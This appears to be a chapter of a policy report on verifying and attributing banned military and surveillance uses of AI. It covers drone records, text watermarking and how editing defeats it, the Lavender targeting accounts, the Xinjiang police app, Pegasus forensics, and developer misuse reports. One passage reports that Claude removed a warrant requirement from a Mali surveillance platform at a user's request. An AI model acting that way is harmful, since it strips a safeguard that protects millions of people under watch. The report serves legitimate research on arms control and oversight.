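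Heavy losses also give investigators more to examine. A wreck may contain flight logs and images. If it has no means of receiving commands, Kallenborn considers this strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A rule requiring a glass box would make the wreck more useful, because a drone without one would violate the treaty whatever its software could do.

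The number of hashes an army sends could show how often it attacks, and their timing could show when, even though each hash reveals nothing about the attack itself. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the hashes in daily or weekly batches, or combining them so that nobody can count them. Opening a record exposes much more, such as the quality of the drone's cameras and the way its crew works. Ideally, a computer in a closed facility would judge the record without showing it to anyone, but this would require turning the laws of war into a program, which Harack and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult. Until such a program exists, human inspectors would have to watch the videos and would learn things an enemy could use.

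Inspectors would also have to check many records. If software had made the decision in one attack in a hundred, and the records always showed it, they would need to check about 300 chosen at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack. They could check fewer by choosing suspicious attacks, but only if outsiders had noticed something odd.

The delay could also be long. Altmann would open a record once it no longer matters to the fighting, and in a long war the army may argue that it still matters. Harack and colleagues think checks could deter some misuse even years afterwards, though other states may trust a system less if it allows such delays.

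### Rewriting a use rule as a rule about things

Lamberth and Scharre offer a different way around the software problem, which is to regulate something visible even if the real concern is the software. A treaty meant to stop swarms of small autonomous drones from hunting people could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

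Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles because it would be easier to verify. Inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But armies would also have to give up weapons they could use lawfully, and Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because too many countries own these vehicles. In their history of arms control, Lamberth and Scharre find that simple, complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules with exceptions. They also find that states resist giving up weapons of high military value, which supports Altmann's pessimism.

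Their other suggestion is to regulate behaviour that rivals can watch, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other vessels. A navy could check this with its own radar, whatever program steers the ship. The approach fails where there is nothing to watch, such as when a state uses AI in commanding its nuclear forces, and a software update can change the behaviour overnight.

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme also rewrites a rule about use as a requirement that the army fit a device and produce a record for every attack. Inspectors then don't have to establish directly that a human decided to attack.

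| Rewritten rule | What inspectors can check | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| No armed small drones | Whether small drones carry weapons | Larger weapons, and civilian drones that someone arms later |
| A glass box on every remotely operated weapon | Registered weapons, captured ones and wrecks | Weapons that nobody finds |
| A sealed record of every attack by such a weapon | Hashes and times, and later the full record | How carefully the operator decided, and attacks by other weapons |

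A strike could pass all of these checks even if its target came from a list drawn up by software in an office. Suppose software ranks the people in a city, and an officer approves the top 300 names without reading the files. A drone crew receives one name with a photograph and an address. The operator watches the house, sees that a man in the doorway matches the photograph, and fires. The record is genuine, both keys are in place and the order came before the launch, but the army has broken the sample use clause because no human judged whether this man should be a target.

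The attack would also violate Gubrud and Altmann's rule that a commander may not rely on a machine's assessment. Their record would not show this, because it begins just before the operator selects the target on the screen. Drafters could extend the record to cover the officer's review of each file. But the army could draw up its lists on a computer that keeps no such record, as it could with a hosting clause.

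If the army sends a pilot to bomb the house instead, there is no glass box, because the weapon is not remotely operated. There is also no glass box when the police watch a whole city without suspicion, because they are not using a weapon.

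## Tracing an output or an attack back to a model and a state

When an attack leaves no sealed record, other states have to work out from the evidence left behind whether AI was involved, which model it was and who is responsible. This is called attribution. After an air strike, radar and bomb fragments may soon show whose aircraft dropped the bomb, but not whether software chose the target. Text and computer intrusions are often easier to trace to a model than to a state. A developer may recognise its own model's work within days but be unable to prove which government was behind the account.

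### Marks in text and images

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In a scheme that the computer scientist John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before it writes each new one. The model slightly favours green tokens, which readers don't notice. Anyone with the key can count them and calculate

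z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The higher z is, the less likely unmarked text is to contain that many green tokens by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 140 green tokens. Unmarked passages of that length would average 100, so z is 5.7, and fewer than one in 100 million of them would score as high.

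Editing weakens the pattern quickly. If someone replaces half the tokens at random, only about a quarter of the tokens still carry the mark, because both a token and the one before it must survive. The expected number of green tokens falls to 110, and about 9 per cent of ordinary passages would score that high. A longer text can make up for this. With 2,000 tokens edited in the same way, the chance of a false alarm is about four in a million. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly rewrite marked text, they needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the mark, with the detector set to allow one false alarm in 100,000.

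Developers can hide similar patterns in the pixels of an image, though cropping and compression can weaken them. In either case the developer has to add the mark, and an army that runs its own copy of a model can usually leave it out. Very short outputs can't carry a reliable mark. If a model returns a name and a score in ten tokens, all ten would be green by chance in one of every 1,024 cases.

A model's wording can also help identify it, though less exactly than a hash identifies a file. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and some of the differences remained after another model rewrote or translated the text. However, the classifier could only choose among those five models. If an army had secretly fine-tuned its own model, such a classifier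 would attribute that model's text to one of the models it knew.

A developer that hosts a model and keeps its outputs can look for the same text elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that used Claude to invent Bengali news stories favouring the Awami League, a political party in Bangladesh. The company found videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok that matched the stored output. The match linked the videos to Claude but did not show whether anyone had ordered the stories. The company traced the work to one person with 29 accounts and found no proof that the party had directed or paid for it.

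A strike or an arrest does not reveal the model output that led to it, so investigators would have no text to test for most uses banned by the sample use clause. They have had to find other evidence.

### Insiders' accounts from Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers gave the most detailed public account of how an army used AI to choose people to attack. +972 Magazine (2024), which published the account, identifies them only by initials. They described Lavender, a system that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, and the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

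The passage most relevant to the use clause, quoted in Longreads (2024), reports that officers did not have to check thoroughly why the system had put someone on the lists, or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name.

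This is evidence about the human decision itself, but it is limited. Fortune (2024) reports that the journalists shared the accounts with the Guardian, so a second newspaper could assess them, but both relied on the same six people. No independent investigator has published an examination of the software or its logs. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked, and outsiders cannot establish from the accounts how the army chose the target of each strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine every target independently.

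In August 2025 the same two publications and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its business records without opening the customer's files. In September it said it had found evidence for parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, and it cut off some services to the unit. Business records cannot show whether the unit had grounds to suspect each caller, but they do not depend on an anonymous officer's memory or motives.

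### A police app from Xinjiang

In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. This surveillance system gathers data about residents and flags people for investigation. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app so that researchers could study its code and recreate many of its screens.

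Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what the app prompts officials to record and report, including the colour of a person's car and the person's height to the centimetre. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, along with behaviour such as avoiding the front door or not socialising with neighbours. The platform can flag people for using more electricity than normal, and the app prompts officers to investigate the relatives of people who have obtained a new phone number. Human Rights Watch concludes that the system collects data on everyone in Xinjiang.

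This would be close to direct evidence of a violation of the surveillance half of the use clause. The instructions show that monitoring did not begin with a suspect, so an inspecting state would not have to guess what the police meant to do with their cameras.

Several kinds of evidence connected the app to the authorities. Chinese official media had reported that police used it, and a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. Its developer belonged at the time to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. Procurement notices listed another of the contractor's subsidiaries as the supplier of the platform. Neither the contractor nor the developer had answered Human Rights Watch's questions by publication.

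The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not the files on particular residents or how the central system decided whom to flag. A trained model and a list of fixed rules could produce the same alert on an officer's phone. The researchers also had only one version of the app, dated 20 November 2017, and the report was published almost a year and a half later. That was still more than three years before the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang.

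### Spyware on phones

Investigators traced Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, without needing AI. The case shows what they can do when a surveillance tool runs on the victim's device.

Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) links attacks on iPhones to the Pegasus spyware, partly through records the phones keep of which programs have used the network. On the phones of the Moroccan activist Maati Monjib and the journalist Omar Radi, a program called "bh" repeatedly ran just after the phone contacted a server known to install Pegasus. On 13 September 2019, its last recorded activity on Radi's phone came 15 seconds after such a contact. The same name appeared in a copy of Pegasus that researchers recovered in 2016 from an attack on an activist in the United Arab Emirates.

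Another group could then test the method. For Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021), researchers received backups of several phones without being told whose they were, and confirmed infections in four. Citizen Lab had independently listed 28 of the 45 suspicious program names in Amnesty International's draft, and had never seen any of the 45 in a legitimate app. Pegasus had also begun deleting some of its records, but the deletion was incomplete, and the resulting gaps became another sign of infection.

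These methods identify NSO's product, but not the customer who used it. Investigators can argue from the choice of victims that a particular government was responsible, since few others would want to spy on a Moroccan activist. That argument is weaker than the technical one. The delay between attack and report also varied widely. The 2021 report covers attacks from 2014 to July 2021, so some were seven years old when it was published and others only weeks old.

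A model that searches a ministry's own databases would leave no such traces. Even if the people under surveillance handed over their phones, examiners would find nothing, because the analysis took place on a state computer.

### A developer's own logs

Using a hosted model leaves traces that the developer holds. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into computer networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Over ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It published its findings in November.

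Anthropic could see from the logs that the model was Claude, and it estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Requests arrived several times a second, too fast for a person to have typed them. The company could not see what the group did with other models or on its own machines.

Anthropic also attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report gives no reasons. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said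 there was further evidence he could not disclose.

The working hours are the weakest of these signs, because other countries share China's time zone and anyone can keep a false schedule. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot judge it without the details. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the tools and computers the attackers used. Other organisations can use these to check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic's report contained none, but Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared them privately with firms and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it.

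Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. That would still make China responsible, but the choice of model would also fit another attacker who wanted China to be blamed. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

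Anthropic's September 2026 collection of cases is more explicit about uncertainty. The company had high confidence that two units using Claude for surveillance were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies, partly because the units had responded to tasks from senior officials. It was less sure whether the state or a contractor was behind two Chinese operations. It had medium confidence that a contractor with government clients was behind one, which produced briefings on dissidents, and low confidence that a contractor was behind the other, which targeted Uyghurs in Syria. A treaty would have to specify when a state is responsible for its contractors, because otherwise whether there had been a violation could depend on whether the state or a contractor was behind the operation.

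Anthropic also warns that the skill shown in an intrusion no longer reveals much about who is behind it, because AI lets one person do what used to take a team. Nationality is also weak evidence that a state is involved. Russia-based users, probably freelancers, developed software with Claude for a drone swarm that could select people as targets and attack them without human approval. The intention was visible in the logs before any known attack, but a freelancer's project is weak evidence of what the Russian army does.

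A surveillance case from Mali shows that a developer can discover a lot about how its model is misused but do little about it. A consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers. For an inspecting state, this would be very strong evidence that the system was meant to work without individual suspicion.

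But the finished platform runs on the agency's own premises and uses local models instead of Claude. Anthropic saw the consultant build it but did not see the agency's later searches. Banning him stopped his work with Claude but left the platform running. Such reports also cover only users who chose a model that somebody was monitoring.

### How chemical investigators name an attacker

In a chemical attack the banned substance reaches the victim, which gives investigators an advantage that none of these AI cases offers. On 1 October 2016 a cylinder of chlorine fell near a hospital in Kafr Zeita, a Syrian town in an area where the government and the opposition were fighting. The investigation team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 people it could name and affecting dozens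 more.

The first piece of physical evidence was the cylinder, which the organisation had held since April 2017. Stamped markings showed that a factory had made it in 2001 to store chlorine. It had broken at the top and was most corroded there, which fitted a release of corrosive gas on impact. Laboratories analysed 12 samples from the cylinder, in addition to one that earlier investigators had collected. Commenting on the markings in March 2026, the OPCW cautioned that industrial gas cylinders are intended for multiple uses.

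The team could not identify the attacker from the chlorine alone, so it had to establish how the cylinder got there. Experts simulated more than 40,000 trajectories. At least five people who had been watching for aircraft around Hama that day pointed to the same airbase, and satellite images taken before and after the attack showed helicopters of the right type there. The team found no sign that any other force had flown the helicopter. It also received recordings said to be of the pilot's radio messages but could not authenticate them.

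The former Syrian government denied using chemical weapons, so the investigators considered whether somebody had staged the attack. One argument against staging was that nobody had documented the munition's design before, and it appeared in later attacks by Syrian forces. Somebody trying to frame the government would probably have copied a design already associated with it.

The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe, which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. International fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal court. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and consulted nine outside experts. It establishes facts for others to act on, but it cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

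A similar team could probably show whose aircraft had bombed a house in a dispute over AI targeting, because much of the evidence that identified the Syrian air force, such as flight paths, witnesses and satellite images, also exists for ordinary bombs. But identifying the air force would not show whether an officer had considered the person the bomb killed. Investigators did not face this problem in Kafr Zeita, because dropping chlorine as a weapon was itself a breach of the ban.

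### What each kind of evidence settled

| Evidence | Was AI involved? | Which model or tool? | Who was responsible? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in a long text | Yes, if the mark survives | The developer's marked model | No | Seconds, once someone has the text and the key |
| Officers' accounts from Gaza | Yes, by testimony that the army disputes | A named system that outsiders have not examined | The Israeli army, according to its own officers | About six months from the start of the war |
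| Police app from Xinjiang | Automated flagging, by an unknown method | A named platform and its suppliers | The Xinjiang authorities | Almost a year and a half from the version examined |
| Traces of Pegasus on phones | Not at issue | NSO's spyware | Only by inference from the victims | Weeks to seven years |
| Anthropic's logs from 2025 | Yes | Claude | China, on evidence that is mostly private | Ten days to map, two months to publish |
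| Chlorine cylinder from Kafr Zeita | Not at issue | A chlorine munition | The Syrian air force, on reasonable grounds | More than nine years |

Only the officers' accounts bear directly on whether a human decided to attack. The police app and the records from Mali come closest to showing that surveillance did not require suspicion of a particular person. All three sources depended on access that another government could not count on: officers willing to talk, a copy of police software, and a consultant who happened to use a hosted model. Harack and colleagues similarly think that monitoring a state without its cooperation is of limited use for checking rules on computation, because other states cannot reliably learn the details of what its computers do.

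How long attribution takes also matters for a treaty meant to give warning. Anthropic could act within days because it already held the logs and needed nobody's permission to read them. The chemical investigators had a stronger public case but no power to compel anyone to hand over information. Syria refused them entry for most of the investigation and first gave them documents in September 2025, nine months after the government they were investigating had fallen.

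## How human rights bodies monitor what states do at home

Human rights investigators often work from outside the country they are investigating, as the investigators of the Kafr Zeita attack did during their years without entry to Syria. The rules they check resemble a ban on AI uses more closely than most arms control rules do. Torture, arbitrary detention and secret surveillance are done by a government to people, mostly out of sight, and other states lose little directly when it breaks the rules. States have still accepted treaties against such conduct, and UN bodies have monitored compliance with them for about half a century.

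One of the treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, already covers part of the sample use clause. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1966, and it forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy. Watching a whole population without suspecting particular people would probably violate the covenant in most cases, although governments dispute how far it restricts the bulk interception of messages. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

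UN monitors have six main instruments:

| Instrument | Access the state must give | Proof required | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State report, with rival reports from civil groups | None beyond its own report | No fixed standard; a committee weighs the accounts | Years between reports, then a queue |
| Peer review by other states | None | No findings of fact | About five years between reviews |
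| Individual complaint | None, but the state must have accepted the procedure | Written evidence from both sides | Several years |
| Expert visit | An invitation | The expert's own judgement | Up to the state, which may never reply |
| Prison visit under the torture convention's protocol | Any place of detention, by consent given in advance | What visitors see and hear in private | Over a decade between visits at the 2023 pace |
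| Commission of inquiry | None | Reasonable grounds | About a year for a first full report |

### Reports, rival reports and peer review

Each of the main human rights treaties has a committee of independent experts, called a treaty body. Governments report to it every few years on how they are carrying out the treaty, and civil society groups send in their own accounts, often called shadow reports. The committee then questions a government delegation in public and publishes its conclusions. A committee member who has seen a prisoner's testimony can ask a minister about it, whereas arms control declarations on biology mostly go unread.

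Leaks can inform these reviews. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, was already due to examine the United States, and it criticised the surveillance in March 2014, only nine months after the leak. It did not review the country again until October 2023.

Many governments report late or not at all. At the end of 2023, 143 of 197 states owed a total of 483 overdue reports, according to the United Nations' *Situation du système des organes conventionnels des droits de l'homme* (2024). The other 54 were up to date, compared with 30 two years earlier. Some reports were more than 25 years late, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a group in Geneva that supports human rights campaigners.

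The committees had a backlog of 373 submitted reports at the end of 2023 and were reviewing about 136 a year, so clearing it would have taken 2.7 years even if states had filed no more. ISHR puts the backlog at 493 in May 2024. The two counts probably cover different things, because states file only about 116 reports a year and the backlog could hardly have grown by 120 in five months.

The UN's shortage of cash has since lengthened the delays. ISHR reports that six committees each cancelled one of their three sessions in 2025, which postponed at least 35 reviews. Early in 2026, several committees met for three weeks or less instead of four. In November, ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reported that states had still not dealt with the shortage.

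Civil society groups are also participating less. *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission to the UN by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other organisations, reports that the number of participants from such groups at the Human Rights Committee's sessions fell from 220 in 2024 to 94 in 2025. Since January 2024, these groups have been unable to brief the committees online during formal sessions, so a small group has to pay for a trip to Geneva, often without knowing whether the session will take place. The organisations behind the submission want more money for the system and may therefore have a reason to stress the decline, but the drop is large. Without shadow reports from civil society groups, a committee has little to compare with the government's account.

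The UN's Universal Periodic Review covers all member states, whatever treaties they have ratified, as UPR Info (2026), a group that follows the process, points out. Each state takes a turn answering questions from other governments, which then recommend changes that the state under review may accept or merely note. The review's file on each country includes the treaty bodies' findings. But the reviewers are diplomats who do not establish facts, and some are lenient with allies. A state can also skip its review, as the United States did in November 2025.

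### Complaints from individuals

Eight of the committees can consider complaints from people who claim that a state has violated their rights. The person must normally have tried the national courts first, and the state must have accepted the procedure. Neither the United States nor China has accepted it under any of the treaties. The committee has no power to search for evidence, so it decides on the papers the two sides send. If a government does not answer a detailed complaint, the committee gives the complaint due weight.

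In 2023 the committees registered about 15 per cent of the complaints they processed. In January 2026 they had 1,604 registered cases pending, according to the United Nations' *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026). At the 2022–23 rate of 288 final decisions a year, deciding those cases would take more than five and a half years. The number of pending cases had fallen from 1,913 two years earlier, but another 616 complaints had passed a first screening and were waiting for further analysis or registration.

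People whose complaints are decided on their merits usually win. At one session in 2025, the Human Rights Committee decided 26 complaints on their merits and found a violation in 25, according to the CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee*. It rejected another 12 as inadmissible and discontinued 13. Weak cases have mostly dropped out before a decision on the merits, so the high rate doesn't mean that the committee believes everybody. The rate is also a poor measure of how common violations are in a country, since only people who know about the procedure and dare to use it complain.

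The Committee on Enforced Disappearances works faster because relatives notice when someone is missing and can ask it to press the government to search at once. From 2012 to the end of 2025 it registered 2,210 such requests, and it closed 538 of them after the missing person was found, 420 of them alive. The committee cannot show that its letters were the reason each person was found.

### Visits and inquiries

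The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, appoints unpaid experts on subjects such as torture and privacy and on particular countries. These experts visit states by invitation, and in 2024 they made 57 visits to 44 states, according to the United Nations' *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). By then 128 states had issued standing invitations to all of these experts, while 16 had received requests to visit but never accepted one. The experts also sent 665 letters about alleged abuses, and fewer than half got a substantive reply that year.

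A government can issue a standing invitation to UN experts and still avoid a visit by never agreeing on a date. ISHR's *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts* counts visit requests from the five years to March 2026. China had 21 awaiting confirmation, the most of any country. Thirteen states had each declined or left pending at least ten requests, and nine of those states sat on the Human Rights Council. The expert on torture alone had 40 pending requests. In an earlier United Nations count of 57 governments, 35 had given that expert no response, 10 had discussed a visit without granting one, and 12 had hosted the expert or offered a firm invitation. Lack of money also now limits each expert to one visit a year instead of two.

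The protocol to the convention against torture comes closest to arms control inspections. The convention had 176 parties in May 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026), and more than 90 of them have joined the protocol. Those that join agree in advance to let a UN subcommittee enter any place where people are held. The government knows when the subcommittee's team will be in the country, but the team can visit a particular police station unannounced and talk to detainees in private. Each country must also set up a national body with similar powers, which can visit far more often. The subcommittee's report stays confidential unless the government agrees to publish it or refuses to cooperate.

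The subcommittee made eight visits in 2023. At that pace, it would visit each party about once every eleven years, or less often. Even a government that consents to visits may not be able to guarantee access to every facility. In October 2022 the subcommittee suspended its visit to Australia because two of the country's states had blocked access to some facilities, and it later cancelled the visit.

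When a government refuses all access, the Human Rights Council can set up a commission of inquiry that works from outside. These commissions normally use the "reasonable grounds" standard, as the chemical investigators did. The commission on North Korea, which the Council created in March 2013, never entered the country. It took testimony from more than 80 witnesses in public hearings and interviewed more than 240 people in private, many of whom had fled. In February 2014 it concluded that North Korea was committing crimes against humanity, and described a system of informers and surveillance that reached into private life.

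That inquiry took 11 months, but the abuses it examined went back decades, and it depended on people who had escaped. The inquiry on Syria began in 2011, and its investigators could not work freely inside the country until after the government fell in December 2024. In March 2026 the Council extended the Syria inquiry for another year, UN Geneva reports. The UN human rights office had warned the Council in a June 2025 letter that shortages of money and staff were "critically impeding" such investigations (OHCHR (2025)).

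### The UN assessment of Xinjiang

The best test of these methods on surveillance is the assessment of Xinjiang by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). According to OHCHR (2022), the UN began receiving reports of serious abuses against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim communities in late 2017. In September 2018 Michelle Bachelet, then the High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked China for unrestricted access. Three years later she had no progress to report, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. She visited China in May 2022 but said the visit was not an investigation. Her office published the assessment on 31 August 2022, the last day of her term.

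The office worked mainly from documents, including Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked police and party files. It also interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been held or worked in detention facilities in Xinjiang since 2016. These witnesses had left China, and their accounts cannot show how common an abuse was, but they are more persuasive where they match the government's own documents, which were not written for foreign readers.

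The assessment described a large, systematic surveillance programme that operated online and in the streets, with checkpoints, facial recognition cameras, and the mass collection of biometric data such as iris scans. It concluded that China had restricted privacy and movement in a sweeping and discriminatory way. It also judged allegations of torture credible, according to the UN News report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022). Its best-known conclusion, that China might have committed crimes against humanity, mainly concerned the detentions.

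These findings would be strong evidence for the surveillance half of the use clause. Like Human Rights Watch's study of a police app three years earlier, they suggest that people were monitored without first being suspected of anything. The office did not need to know which algorithm flagged whom, and it could not have found out without access to the police computers.

China firmly opposed the release of the assessment, as The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position* records, and denied the findings in a reply of more than 100 pages. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even holding a debate on the assessment. In August 2024 the human rights office said many of the problematic laws and policies were still in place.

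In October 2019, almost three years before the UN assessment, the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, over abuses in Xinjiang. Other states could dismiss this move as politics more easily than the UN assessment, because the United States relied on its own judgement and was a rival of China.

### Do human rights treaties change what governments do?

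*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the Yale legal scholar Oona Hathaway, was the first large statistical study of whether states that ratify human rights treaties treat people better. She compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas, including torture and fair trials. For torture, she graded each country from 1 to 5 using the US State Department's annual reports. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after she adjusted for other influences, such as wealth, war and the form of government, ratification was often associated with no improvement, and in some cases with worse practice than she would have expected. She argued that governments win praise as soon as they join a treaty but have little to lose by breaking it when monitoring is weak, and that ratifying may even relieve the pressure on them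 to change.

Hathaway's result is hard to interpret because countries choose whether to ratify, and a government with a torture problem may join because it is under pressure. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons tried to correct for this by using influences on ratification that should not affect torture, such as how hard it is to approve a treaty under a country's constitution. She also looked at different kinds of country separately, and the torture convention appeared to help in those that were partly democratic or in transition. It made little difference in stable democracies, which had less to improve, or in stable dictatorships, where nobody could use it against the government.

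Simmons argues that human rights treaties work through people inside the country. Treaties give lawyers an argument to use in court and campaigners a promise to hold the government to. Other states play a small part because they have little reason to punish a government for how it treats its own citizens. An average over all countries can therefore hide a real effect in some of them, which explains part of her disagreement with Hathaway.

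In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that organisations such as Amnesty International look harder for abuse than they used to, look in more places, and count more acts as abuse, so a country's grade can stay the same while its conduct improves. Suppose the police beat 1,000 detainees one year and 800 a decade later. If monitors hear of 20 per cent of the beatings in the first year and 40 per cent in the later one, reported beatings rise from 200 to 320.

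Fariss combined graded reports from 1949 to 2010 with records of events such as mass killings, using a statistical model that allowed the graders' standards to change over time. He estimated that respect for human rights had improved and that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better practice rather than worse.

Fariss's correction depends on assumptions that others dispute. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) replaced the data on common abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same upward trend, so the improvement came mostly from the records of mass killings. When they let all the indicators count on similar terms, the improvement disappeared. Standards of reporting very probably did get stricter, as Fariss says, but nobody has settled by how much. Governments under an AI treaty would have the same problem, because the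 number of known violations would rise as investigators learned to recognise banned uses, even if armies and police forces were behaving better.

Ratification is also a crude measure, because it treats a government that answers a committee's questions every four years like one that has never filed a report. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Cosette Creamer and Simmons instead studied the reports that states had sent to the Committee against Torture, and found that participation in the process was associated with less widespread torture. They also found signs that participation could reduce torture through shadow reports, press coverage and debate in national parliaments around the time of a review. Governments that report may already be more willing to change, and statistical controls can only partly rule that out. If Creamer and Simmons are right about the mechanism, though,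 the recent fall in civil groups' participation threatens the part of the process most responsible for reducing torture.

For *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley worked with researchers in 16 countries to trace the law, the practice and the amount of torture over 30 years. The most effective measure was good practice in the first hours of detention, such as telling the family, calling a lawyer and having a doctor examine the prisoner. Prosecuting torturers came second, and independent visits to places of detention came third. Bodies that only receive complaints had no measurable effect, and laws did little unless officials followed them. An organisation that campaigns for prison visits commissioned the study, which nonetheless did not rank visits first. Sixteen countries is a small sample for ranking measures that states often adopt together.

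All these studies cover abuses whose victims know what happened to them. Their results suggest that a ban on AI surveillance would do the most good in countries with some independent judges and journalists, and the least in the closed states that other governments worry about most. Surveillance could also weaken the monitoring itself, because a government that reads everyone's messages can find out who is talking to a UN committee.

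### Victims who never learn of the model

Human rights bodies depend on testimony. A prisoner knows that a guard beat him, but someone whose messages a model has searched usually does not notice. Families of people killed in an air strike can tell investigators about the strike, but not whether an officer read the file. For the sample use clause, the best witnesses would be the officials who ran the system.

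Courts can sometimes review secret surveillance without proof that it was used against the person complaining. In 2006 Roman Zakharov, who ran a Russian publishing company, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Russian law let the security services intercept mobile phone calls in secret. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his, but in December 2015 the court let him challenge the law because Russia gave people no effective way to find out whether their calls had been intercepted. It examined the laws and the equipment that phone companies had to install, and ruled that the safeguards were too weak. The case took nine years, and Russia has been outside the court's jurisdiction since September 2022.

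The same approach would suit an AI treaty. A committee could ask whether national law requires a named officer to approve each target, or a judge to approve each search, and whether anybody outside the chain of command can read the logs. Carver and Handley's results suggest that checking the law alone would not be enough. The AI equivalent of calling a lawyer in the first hours might be a duty to tell people, after a set time, that the police had used a model to search their data. Germany already requires the authorities to notify many targets of secret surveillance once it is safe to do so. If notices went out to 50,000 people in a city where judges had approved 400 searches, outsiders would learn of the discrepancy without access to police computers.

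Notification would not help monitor targeting, at least during a war, because no army will tell a living enemy that he is on its target list. A duty to tell families afterwards how the army chose a target would expose its sources, and the families would still have to rely on the army's own account.

### Is a finding that comes years later soon enough?

Delay in exposing a violation weakens deterrence. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains one unit of benefit a year from a banned use, discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, and expects a 50 per cent chance of exposure. If exposure would come after one year, a penalty of about 2.2 units is enough to outweigh the gain. If it would come after four years, roughly the time between Bachelet's request for access and the Xinjiang assessment, the penalty has to be about 10.5 units. That is nearly five times as much, and it leaves out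 what the government continues to gain if nobody exposes it. China did not face even a debate after the Xinjiang assessment.

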